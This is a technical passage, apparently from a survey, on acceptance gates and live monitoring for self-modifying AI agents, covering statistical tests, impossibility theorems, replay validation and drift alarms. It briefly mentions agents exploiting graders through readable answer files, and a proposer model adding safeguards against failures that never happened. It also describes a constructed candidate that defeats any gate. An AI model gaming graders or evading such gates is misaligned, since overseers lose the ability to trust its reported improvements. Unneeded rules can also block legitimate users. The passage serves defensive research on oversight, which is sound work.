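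The table averages the published results over the six combinations. It includes two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which differ in how they calculate the lower limit on a candidate's gain. The fourth column gives the share of improving candidates that each gate accepted, and the last gives the largest fall in test score during a run, averaged over the runs.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that didn't improve | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall (points) |
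|--|--|--|--|--|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 |

The share of accepted changes that didn't improve the test score was 45.59% with the greedy gate and 2.78% with TRUST. This measure includes changes that left the score unchanged, so it's stricter than the false evolution rate that TRUST guarantees. The result was far better than the guarantee, which would have allowed 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by ten points or more.

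The evidence for higher final scores is weaker. TRUST finished 1.2 points ahead of the greedy gate on average, which is within the noise, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The useless changes that the greedy gate accepted often did little lasting damage. PACE made slightly fewer errors than TRUST but finished 2.4 points behind it. Noise from five runs would not usually produce a gap that large, though TRUST's advantage may depend on its settings.

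The tolerance, ε, made a particularly large difference. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRUST accepted no changes when ε was zero, gained 4.9 points at 0.05, and gained 11.6 points at 0.10, the value in the main experiment. The gain was the same at 0.15, but 58% of accepted changes brought no improvement and the largest fall in score during a run averaged 5.3 points. A developer with a different agent would have to find a suitable value without looking at the audit results.

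The greedy gate's main disadvantage was the risk of a large loss in the middle of a run. In round 17 of one APPS run, the proposer told the agent to stop working on a program once the agent expected it to pass the first example. Four gate tasks improved, two got worse and 34 stayed the same, so the gate accepted the change. On the 300 test tasks, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one task, the new program handled the first example but not a case covered by the second.

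A shared error budget need not block nearly all progress, despite the Statistical Gödel Machine's poor results. With the Hoeffding formula and 40 tasks, the first test requires a measured gain of about 32 points, and the tenth requires 47. A betting test with the same error allowance and a bet of 0.5 could accept the first candidate after six straight wins, a gain of 15 points on 40 tasks. The experiment therefore compared different statistical tests as well as different ways to divide the budget.

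### Choosing what to guarantee

The methods limit different kinds of error, so a figure such as 5% or 30% means something different for each.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee requires | Improvements it tends to miss |
|--|--|--|--|
| PACE | Each useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of acceptance | Tasks that earlier decisions haven't exposed | Small gains, especially with few tasks |
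| Statistical Gödel Machine | At most a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the whole run | A valid test every time; with a reused pool, the guarantee covers only that pool | Small gains, increasingly so in later tests |
| TRUST | On average, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the score by ten points or more | An upper limit on the advantage from reused tasks | Most improving candidates in the experiments, though fewer than PACE |
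| Reusable holdout | Reported scores stay close to the truth | Many tasks and a limited number of disagreements with the development score | Any that arrive after the budget runs out |
| The Ladder | The best posted score stays close to the truth | Many tasks | Gains smaller than the step |

A limit on the share of accepted changes that are bad suits a search in a sandbox, where the developer can discard a bad version. It is less suitable for an agent that can issue refunds or delete files, because one bad change among many good ones may still do serious damage. If every candidate is unacceptable, TRUST's 30% limit permits a 30% chance of accepting at least one. A developer who can't tolerate that needs a smaller q or a limit on the chance of accepting any bad change, and must expect to miss more improvements.

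The developer can reduce both kinds of error by sending fewer candidates to the gate. Suppose the proposer has 30 candidates and the developer has 200 held-out tasks. Testing every candidate on 40 tasks would use each task six times on average. If the proposer first compares the candidates on development tasks and submits only the best five, the gate can test each one on 40 new tasks. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule with a bet of 0.5, the last test would then need 16 straight wins instead of 25. The developer would lose any good candidates that ranked too low on the development tasks.

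## What an acceptance test cannot guarantee

More tasks and stricter rules make a gate's mistakes rarer, but no automatic gate can rule them out. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is easy, since a gate can reject everything to avoid accepting bad changes or accept everything to avoid missing good ones.

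### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues treat agents as computer programs and choose a very simple target. A program p scores J(p) = 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. The program has no time limit. The gate receives the code of the incumbent p and the candidate q, and it must always stop and either accept or reject q.

Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a candidate q that works like this:

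1. Run the gate on the incumbent and on q's own code.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has accepted a useless change. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. The gate always accepts or rejects, so it must make one of these mistakes on q.

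The candidate seems to need a copy of itself inside itself, which is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs. Programs that print their own source code use the same technique. The candidate computes the decision in advance, so its output is fixed before anyone tests it.

Suppose a gate runs each candidate for a million steps and accepts it only if it outputs 1 in that time. One candidate, q, starts by running a copy of the gate on itself. That copy runs q for a million steps, so q can't finish within the limit and the gate rejects it. But if q runs for longer, its copy of the gate finishes and rejects q, and q then outputs 1. A limit of two million steps might be long enough for this q, but another candidate would be rejected under the new limit and still output 1 later.

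The argument applies to any target that depends only on what the program does and can take at least two values, one better than another. A better proxy wouldn't help, because the theorem also covers gates that test for the target directly.

### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover how a program is written, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever approve a fraudulent refund.

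For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem, and they claim no new mathematical technique. But their proof constructs a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and they use the same construction to prove a result about search.

A search has an easier job than a gate, since it only has to find one improvement on the proposer's list if there is one. But no search can always do this, even if it can read the proposer's code. Suppose the list contains copies of the incumbent and one other candidate, which runs the search and outputs 0 if the search chooses it and 1 if not. The search then either chooses a useless change or misses the only improvement on the list.

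Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to a different question, whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. No algorithm can answer this for every system, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This rules out certifying all future versions in advance. The result matters less for a developer who tests each new version before installing it, though those tests have the limits described here.

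### Random, hidden and human gates

A gate cannot get around the theorem by tossing coins so that no candidate can predict its decision, even if it only has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Because the gate always stops, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. A second gate could then accept whenever that probability is at least one half. It would use no randomness and make no mistakes, which the theorem rules out.

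This doesn't contradict tests such as PACE, which limit false acceptances but may miss any number of improvements. The random gate in the theorem has to accept every improvement, however small, at least two-thirds of the time.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to find a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues call secrecy a defence against a specific attacker. Secrecy also weakens with use, because each decision leaks some information about the gate. If the gate changes its behaviour over time, some candidate still defeats it in each state. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either, because one program could simulate them all.

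The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. Human judgement might help, but the theorem isn't evidence that people judge changes well.

A developer can also give up one of the two goals, as Schmidhuber did by requiring a proof for every change. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every change such a gate accepts by working through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements.

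*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a statistical limit that applies whether or not candidates run the gate. Suppose a gate accepts or rejects changes based on features that good and bad changes partly share. If it tightens its standard fast enough to keep its total risk finite over an endless run, it will usually accept only a finite number of improvements. An error budget that shrinks like the Statistical Gödel Machine's has the same weakness unless later tests collect more evidence. The limit doesn't apply to gates that require a proof of safety.

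### What a time limit restores

Perfect decisions become possible again if the developer limits the test. Moser and colleagues limit the number of steps each program may run, the number of proposals, and the time the proposer may take to produce each one. The search runs the incumbent, then each proposal in turn, and returns the first that scores higher within these limits. It always stops, and it returns a proposal if and only if one beats the incumbent's measured score within the limits.

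The earlier trick fails here because the search takes longer than any single candidate is allowed to run. A candidate that attempts the whole search runs out of time and scores 0, so rejecting it is correct by the measured score. But the candidate may still output 1 after the limit, so the guarantee covers only J_T, which counts what a program achieves within T steps, and not J. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Rice's theorem in a similar way, by judging modifications only on behaviour within a fixed time.

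Most of the gates in earlier sections already have time limits and finite lists of proposals, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out their ranking candidates correctly by test score. But exact scores are often impractical to compute. Moser and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and the probabilities are known. Computing an exact score then means covering every possible course of events. If a customer could respond in ten ways at each of 20 turns, there would be 10²⁰ conversations to consider. A real gate has to test a sample of them, so its scores have sampling error.

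### When the measured score rises and true performance falls

A gate that always measures the bounded score correctly can still approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs and a test that stops each task after a fixed time. Suppose the original agent can solve all ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update lets the agent solve one more task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another at all.

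| Version | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved later | Failed | True score |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the measured score rises in every round, but the true score falls from ten to five. In general, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of these programs runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

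The loss from one update can be much larger than the measured gain. If, after the first update, the agent solved one task quickly and failed the other nine, its measured score would rise by one even though its true score would fall from ten to one.

Whether this decline counts as a loss depends on the target. If customers leave after a minute, a correct answer after an hour is worth nothing, so a one-minute limit measures the right thing. The decline is a loss when late answers still have value and the developer set the limit to save money. The chain proves that such a decline is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens.

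Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the same limit in each round for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a long enough limit, version 5 in the table scores five and the original scores ten. Version 5's score alone wouldn't show a decline, so the developer should keep old versions and retest them too.

This need not add much testing time. Suppose each round tests two versions, and after every 20 rounds the developer retests the incumbent and the original with ten times the time limit. The 20 rounds require 40 ordinary tests, and the two long tests take at most as long as 20 ordinary ones, so total testing time rises by at most half. However, the long tests still miss losses that appear only beyond the longer limit. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast performance could decline if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

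### Capacity and learnability

A second theoretical limit is how much we can learn from a finite set of tasks about an agent that keeps expanding what it can do. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) study this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first released as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025). They treat each version of an agent as a predictor, a rule that gives an answer for every input, and ask how large a family of predictors the agent can choose from.

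They measure the size of a family by its capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which the family contains a predictor for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose an agent approves refunds for all orders above some value and refuses the rest. With a single order, some cut-off approves it and another refuses it. With two orders, of $20 and $50, no cut-off approves the $20 order and refuses the $50 one. The capacity of this family is therefore 1.

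Suppose the agent approves the orders on a list of up to 50 order numbers and no others. For any 50 past orders, some list matches every decision the staff made, even if they decided by tossing a coin. The capacity is 50, and a perfect score on those 50 orders is no evidence that the agent will handle the next one correctly.

A family is learnable, in the sense Wang and colleagues use, if the developer can name in advance a number of examples that will be enough to find a predictor close to the best in the family. That number has to work for any mix of tasks, as long as the examples are independent draws from it. For a family with capacity K, an allowed error ε and an allowed probability of failure δ, the number grows roughly as

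(K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

If a family of predictors has infinite capacity, no fixed number of examples is enough to ensure learning on every mix of tasks. A learnable family also doesn't guarantee good performance, since even the best predictor in a small family may be poor.

For a self-modifying agent, the relevant family of predictors is all those the agent could reach through changes its acceptance rule allows. Wang and colleagues prove that this family is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite.

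Limiting the capacity available at each step isn't enough. An agent with a hard-coded list of approved orders contains one predictor at a time, and a single predictor has a capacity of zero. But if the agent can replace its list with any list of any length, the family of predictors it can reach has infinite capacity. The 2025 version of the paper limited capacity at each step, and the later version corrects this by limiting the capacity of the whole family the agent can reach.

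The condition is of limited practical use because every real agent has limited storage, and so has finite capacity. Even a small agent can have far too much capacity for a gate to test reliably. If an agent can change only a 1,000-character prompt, and each character can be one of 100 symbols, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A gate would need about 920,000 tasks, by Dwork and colleagues' counting formula, to have a 95% chance of scoring every prompt within five points of its true score.

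### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The developer first fixes a family of predictors with capacity at most K, then collects a validation set, which does the work of a gate set. The rule accepts a change only if it meets both conditions:

- The agent's error rate on the validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- The changed agent can reach only predictors inside the fixed family.

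ε is the largest sampling error that the developer expects for any predictor in the family, and τ is the smallest real gain worth accepting. The incumbent's measured error may be too high by up to ε and the candidate's too low by up to ε, so up to 2ε of the measured gain may be luck, but the remaining τ must be real. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change in the run.

The rule also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the agent starts with a 40% error rate, the best predictor in the family has 10%, and τ is two points, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

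Developers can reuse the same validation set throughout because ε already accounts for every predictor in the family, but they must choose the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't remove the cap by editing either gate.

The sampling error ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n) for n validation tasks, multiplied by a constant not given in the theorem. Suppose the constant is 1, K is 10 and δ is 5%. With 5,200 tasks, ε is five points, so a change must improve the measured score by ten points plus τ. With 40 tasks, ε is 57 points, so no change could pass because the required improvement would exceed 100 points.

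Developers also need a way to measure capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the number of parameters in a neural network, the size of a document collection or the number of functions in a tool library. These are easy to count, but the theorem needs an upper limit on the capacity of everything the agent can reach, and nobody has a good way to calculate that for a language model with editable prompts and tools. Counting tools also understates the effect of adding one very powerful tool, such as the ability to run any code.

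In an experiment in the 2025 version, a learner under the two-gate rule finished with a test loss of 0.350, while one that kept expanding its family finished at 0.409 (lower is better). This shows the mechanism working, but the comparison policy was designed to keep expanding, so the result is weak evidence about agents built on language models.

A stronger objection is that large neural networks often do well on new data with far fewer examples than such theorems require. Wang and colleagues accept this, but worry that a self-modifying agent can keep accepting changes that increase its capacity until no guarantee holds for every mix of tasks. An agent without such a guarantee may still perform well, but only testing it on new tasks can show whether it does. Wang and colleagues' theorems also assume that the mix of tasks stays the same, which is unlikely once an agent has been in use for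 months.

### What follows for an ordinary proposer

These are worst-case results, and proposers in practice may not be adversarial. A language model asked to improve a prompt is unlikely to write a program that runs the gate and does the opposite. Moser and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't prevent self-improvement or make gates useless. Any automatic gate must be wrong about infinitely many candidates, since otherwise a programmer could make it perfect by adding a finite list of exceptions. But there are infinitely many possible programs, so we can't infer from this how often a gate will be wrong about the ones it receives.

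The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for the failures in earlier sections. Agents that exploited graders did so through particular faults, such as readable answer files, which developers can fix. The theorem is also a poor reason to reject a gate. Since no gate can be perfect, the right comparison is with the other gates a developer could use, and with not letting the agent modify itself.

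An acceptance means that the candidate did better on certain tasks, within certain time limits, after the gate had evaluated a certain number of proposals. A developer should record the tasks, the time limits and the number of proposals with each accepted version, so that anyone who relies on the result knows its limits.

Restricting what the agent may change also reduces the number of tasks needed to test it. Suppose the agent may change only the amount above which refunds need approval, and must choose a whole-dollar value from $20 to $100. It then has 81 possible versions, and the developer can test them all on the same tasks. By the counting formula, about 1,620 tasks are enough for a 95% probability that every version's measured score is within five percentage points of its true score. If the agent may also rewrite its prompt, the same guarantee requires hundreds of thousands of tasks.

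## Watching performance after a change goes live

Once an accepted change goes live, the agent gets requests that the gate's tests didn't include, and the developer has to use live results to find out whether the gain is real and lasting.

### Why live results depart from the test

Requests change over time. If a shop starts selling furniture in September, customers ask about delivery to the third floor, which none of the held-out emails from July mention.

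Results also arrive late or never. The support company never hears from customers who gave up, and if it counts a ticket as solved after seven days closed, it learns nothing about Monday's change until the following Monday.

Accepted changes can interfere with each other. Suppose one rule requires the agent to refund any order under $50 at once, and a later rule requires it to offer a replacement before any refund. The gate tested the second rule with the first already in place, but it would have missed the conflict if few of its tasks involved orders under $50. An agent with 70 rules has 2,415 pairs of rules that could conflict.

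Changing an agent can alter which tasks it receives. Suppose 80% of tickets are easy, and the agent gets 95% of the easy tickets and half of the hard ones right, for an average of 86%. A change then makes its replies so clear that half of the easy tickets stop coming. The agent's average falls to 80%, although it is no worse at either kind of ticket.

### Replaying recorded sessions

A developer can use recorded sessions to test a change on real cases without exposing any customer to it. The candidate handles the request from a past session, and a grader compares the new result with the old one. The developer can replay sessions that went wrong to see whether the change fixes them, as well as protected cases, which went well, to see whether it breaks them.

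A replay, like any test built from past cases, requires someone to restore the data as they stood at the time. If the candidate asks the customer a question that the incumbent never asked, the recording contains no answer, so someone has to simulate one.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built replay into an agent that writes rules for itself while it works. Their system has four stages:

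1. *Detect.* After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises a flag if the best score is still below 0.5 after ten scores without a real gain, or if a score drops more than 0.15 below the best so far. A second check then looks for an actual error, such as a wrong tool call. Only a confirmed error becomes a case for later replay.
2. *Notice.* The harness writes the finding to a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up.
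3. *Heal.* The agent inspects the record and writes a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action." The rule applies provisionally.
4. *Validate.* A gate that the agent can't edit decides whether the rule stays for future sessions.

The gate replays up to three failure cases similar to the one that led to the rule, and up to two protected cases. It keeps the rule only if the score that prompted it rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

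### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran the agent with and without this system in 16 matched pairs, one for each combination of four models and four sets of tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps; Terminal-Bench; and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244.

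Replay decided about 800 of these proposals, with 420 accepted and 383 rejected. Of the rejected rules, 172 didn't improve the failure that prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, did improve it but damaged something that had worked. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted those 211 too, so a third of the rules it accepted would have done measurable damage in replay.

The count of 211 could be too low. If a rule damages one in ten of the things an agent does well, two protected cases chosen at random will include a damaged one only 19% of the time. The protected cases also come from recorded sessions in which something else went wrong, so the gate may never replay sessions that went well throughout.

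But the count could also be too high, because the agents behave somewhat randomly and the gate normally replays each case once. With five cases and four scores per case, a rule has 20 chances to fail. If each score had a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject about a third of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. It is plausible that local fixes often cause damage elsewhere, and this fits the regressions in earlier sections, but 55% is a rough figure.

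The average task score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the gain was clearly larger than the noise in only two. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 1.8% to 5.4%. On the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, the score rose from 0.669 to 0.701.

These gains don't show that the gate helped. The agent without the system wrote no rules, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the rules, the extra diagnosis and the gate. Tayebati and colleagues say the missing experiment is one in which the agent's rules take effect immediately and everything else stays the same. The system cost 1.72 times as much as the agent alone, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for each turn's evaluation.

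### When replay is impossible

On Terminal-Bench, testing one rule by replay would have required rebuilding and rerunning the whole task environment, so the gate used a weaker forward trial. It activated the rule, monitored the next three sessions, and kept the rule if the failure stopped or its rate fell by at least five percentage points. If no earlier record existed, the gate used 100% as the earlier failure rate.

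Under that assumption, the gate rejects a rule only if all three sessions fail. If the failure occurs in half of all sessions and the rule does nothing, the gate still keeps the rule 87.5% of the time. The forward trial also includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. In the four Terminal-Bench runs, the system rejected no rules.

A company in this position could make the trial stricter by waiting for more sessions and running half of them under the old rules for comparison. But if the failure is rare, the trial will take weeks, and the company will be using an untested rule with customers in the meantime.

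### Good rules that add up to a worse agent

Tayebati and colleagues also tracked how the advantage over the plain agent changed as rules accumulated. They had the necessary records for five runs. The two on AppWorld went differently:

| Lead over the plain agent | First quarter of tasks | Second | Third | Last | Active rules, first to last quarter |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.031 | +0.001 | +0.040 | +0.018 | 10 to 47 |
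| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 | 13 to 70 |

With Luna, the agent went from leading the plain agent to trailing it, although the gate had approved every rule individually. The agent may have had too much text to attend to, since its input per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the plain agent. Or the rules may have conflicted with each other. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

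The decline has a p-value of 0.02. With five runs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would show a trend that strong by luck, so the decline is a warning sign but not an established effect.

The system's safeguard against such a decline was to replay its stored cases under all the active rules together and raise an alarm if any score dropped by 0.05 or more. It missed the decline for reasons that would apply to many replay tests. The stored cases covered only recorded failures, while the decline was spread over all tasks. The average loss was also smaller than 0.05. And if the decline happened because the agent looked up the wrong rules among many, replaying an old case might not recreate that situation.

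*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied accumulation more directly by adding parts to an agent in stages and retesting it on earlier tasks. The benchmark has 802 tasks and includes 520 tools, 42 written skills and 62 specialist agents that a lead agent can call. In the simplest version, the model and its prompts stay the same and the agent remembers nothing between stages. Everything it needed for the earlier tasks remains available alongside a growing number of alternatives.

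On the headline measure in Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% as skills accumulated and 46.4% as specialist agents accumulated. These are relative losses, and the 46.4% loss starts from a very low level. With the full pool of specialists, the agent passed only 8.8% of 148 business tasks (about 13) and 4.2% of 63 others (about three). The project page gives 34.7% as the largest such loss, so the exact figure seems to depend on the measure.

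An average can hide losses on old tasks. An agent passed 30.2% of 454 business tasks with the full catalogue of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task needed. It used 2.8 times as many tokens with the full catalogue. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have approved the full catalogue and missed that some older tasks had stopped working.

Letting the agent learn between stages didn't reliably help. On the business tasks, a method that stores lessons about tool use raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. On the smaller set of tasks, most methods did no better than an agent that learned nothing. In that set, GEPA and Meta-Harness, two optimisers from an earlier section, maintained performance on old tasks but did worse on newly added ones. The set has 63 tasks, and about one in nine were passed, so a few tasks can change Ke and colleagues' figures a lot. Still, the study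 gives good reason to report old and new tasks separately, and to test removing tools as well as adding them.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

A proposer that searches live records for failures may also report some that never happened. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Guardrails* with a simple board game in which software could determine exactly whether a move was legal. They showed a language model records of games and offered it a short list of safeguards to add. One safeguard blocked violations of a special rule that was never broken in those games.

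The model never added the safeguard in 60 runs with unremarkable games, but it did in 15 of 60 runs where some games contained a repeated square, which broke no rule. Its explanations cited moves that the records marked as legal. The model seems to have carried over a rule about repetition from chess and similar games. Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no false alarms in 180 runs.

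Two small changes to the text each reduced the 15 cases to zero. One removed a statement that the games were failing and needed fixing, and the other added a sentence saying the list of rules was complete. Developers of self-modifying agents can make both changes, since an instruction such as "find what went wrong this week" assumes that something went wrong.

One loop kept any safeguard that didn't lower the score, and after four rounds it had added the useless one in 11 of 60 runs. The loop had no way to remove safeguards, and removing this one wouldn't have raised the score anyway. A stricter gate that required the score to improve still accepted it twice, both times bundled with safeguards that did work.

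Wang and colleagues then required the proposer to cite a recorded failure, and confirmed that the safeguard prevented it. The useless safeguard was never accepted, which the rule guaranteed because there was no real failure to cite. The more informative result is that both useful safeguards were accepted every time.

The effect came mostly from one model, which accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and the study used one artificial game. The useless safeguard also did no harm beyond making the harness larger. In a company, an unnecessary rule might block real customers, and there would be no exact check to expose it. Failures are also harder to confirm there, because graders make mistakes. Tayebati and colleagues found that, during development of the Self-Healing Harness, judges wrongly blamed the agent for using the harness's own tools in 14% of sampled explanations. Clearer instructions to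 the judges cut this to 0.17%.

### Running the candidate alongside, then releasing it to a few

After replay, the developer can test the candidate on live requests. The incumbent replies to each customer as usual, while the candidate receives a copy of the request and writes a reply that is never sent. Because the requests are current, the test doesn't go out of date. The developer has to block the candidate's actions so that, for example, a customer doesn't get the same refund twice. The test can't show whether the candidate's replies would have satisfied customers, or what customers would have written next, because they never see those replies.

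Some customers have to receive a new version before the company can see how it performs in live use. In a staged release, the company gives it to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and increases the share if results hold up. Random selection makes these customers comparable to those still using the old version. Randomly assigning individual tickets instead would be worse, because one customer might then deal with both versions in the same conversation.

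Suppose the company handles 1,000 tickets a day and gives the candidate 5% of them, or 50 a day. The incumbent solves 70%.

| Candidate's true rate | Tickets needed for an 80% chance of noticing | Days at 50 a day |
|--|--|--|
| 60% | about 140 | 3 |
| 68% | about 3,300 | 66 |

(These figures use a single test at the 5% level and treat the incumbent's rate as known.) Each ticket's outcome takes another seven days to arrive, so the company notices the serious fault after about ten days, when the candidate has received about 500 tickets. If every customer had received the new version at once, it would have received about 7,000 tickets during the seven-day wait alone. A small release won't reveal a two-point loss in any reasonable time, and it provides little evidence about rare cases. If one ticket in 500 concerns a stolen account, the candidate will receive about one every ten days.

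### Alarms on a rising error rate

Once everyone has the new version, the company needs to know when its results get worse. If the company compares the error rate with a fixed limit every day, chance will eventually set off a false alarm, just as repeatedly checking an ordinary test eventually lets a useless candidate through.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents an alarm that the company can check after every ticket. The paper distinguishes harmful changes in the incoming data from harmless ones. For example, if customers start to write in a different style but the agent makes no more errors than before, there is no reason to interrupt anyone.

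The alarm works like this:

1. Measure the error rate on a held-out sample and calculate an upper limit, U, for the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in errors that the company can accept.
3. After each graded live ticket, calculate a lower limit, L, for the average live error rate so far.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L > U + tolerance.

L has to come from a formula that holds at all times simultaneously. If U and L each have a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the company keeps watching. The guarantee holds even if the mix of tickets drifts gradually, as long as the tickets are independent.

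Suppose the support agent got 10% of 1,000 held-out tickets wrong. A standard formula gives a U of 14.3%, so with a tolerance of five points the alarm line is 19.3%. The table shows roughly when the alarm would go off, using a simple formula for L and assuming the observed error rate matches the true one.

| True live error rate | Graded tickets before the alarm |
|--|--|
| 18% | No alarm |
| 22% | 3,600 |
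| 25% | 720 |
| 30% | 210 |
| 40% | 70 |

At 18%, errors have risen by eight points, well beyond the tolerance, but the company can't rule out that the original rate was already 14%. A larger held-out sample would lower the alarm line. Podkopaev and Ramdas also recommend formulas that give tighter limits when results vary little. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* describes a related alarm whose expected delay likewise shortens as the increase in errors grows. (It appeared in 2023.)

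The average error rate since release reacts slowly to a change after a long stable period. If the agent handles 2,000 tickets at a 10% error rate and then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 2,800 more tickets instead of 210, because the good early results keep the average low. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every point in time and responding to the first alarm. This replaces the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm with a long average time between false alarms.

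It makes sense to start a new count each time a self-modifying agent's change is accepted, since a jump in errors is most likely then. Each new count adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company should divide a false-alarm budget among the counts. The held-out error rate used to set the alarm line should come from the audit set, because the winning change's gate score is too optimistic and would set the line too low.

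All of this depends on grading live tickets. If staff grade a random tenth of them, the agent will have served 2,100 customers by the time 210 tickets are graded. Checking only the tickets that customers complain about would be quicker, but it would overstate the error rate and miss everyone who accepted a wrong answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas as its benchmark and aims to shorten the delay before a correct alarm.

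### Correcting for changes the agent causes

An alarm can't tell whether errors rose because the agent got worse or because its own change brought in harder tickets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* tries to allow for the second possibility before the gate accepts an edit. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, and the gate accepts the edit only if

L − κ × W ≥ −τ

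L is a lower limit on the candidate's gain, and τ is the loss the developer will tolerate. W measures how different the two versions' rewards are. If both versions have the same number of tasks, W is the average gap between rewards of the same rank after each version's rewards are sorted from lowest to highest. κ represents how strongly a change in the agent shifts the data it later encounters.

Suppose the candidate's rewards average eight points higher, L is five points, W is eight points and τ is zero. If κ is 0.5, the correction is four points and the gate accepts the edit. If κ is 0.7, the correction is 5.6 points and the gate rejects it.

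Under this correction, a bigger improvement brings a bigger penalty, because W is never smaller than the difference between the two averages. If κ is 1 or more, the left side can never be above zero, so the gate would reject every improvement unless the developer tolerated some loss. W also compares rewards on the same tasks, so it measures differences in how the two versions behave but not changes in which customers write in.

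Sengupta, who designed the system, acknowledges that the correction works only if the developer knows an upper limit for κ, and that nobody has shown the overall error guarantee holds when the agent both proposes the edits and shifts the data. The gate also widens its margin when the incumbent's results show a trend, but the trend test comes from work on data that change for outside reasons. Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments did not test it.

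A company can get some of this information from its staged release. If it sorts tickets by type and compares the agent's success within each type, a shift towards hard tickets won't look like a loss of skill. Keeping a few customers on the old version for longer also helps, since new products and holidays affect both groups. It doesn't help measure effects of the change that spread to both groups, such as customers telling each other how to get a quick refund.

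### Rolling back

When an alarm is correct, the company needs to restore an earlier version quickly. That requires a complete record of each version: the prompts, tools, code and settings, the exact language model, and the contents of the agent's memory. In the Self-Healing Harness, each rule is a separate piece of text and is recorded with the case it improved, the score used and the size of the improvement. Someone who doubts a rule can then look up why the agent has it.

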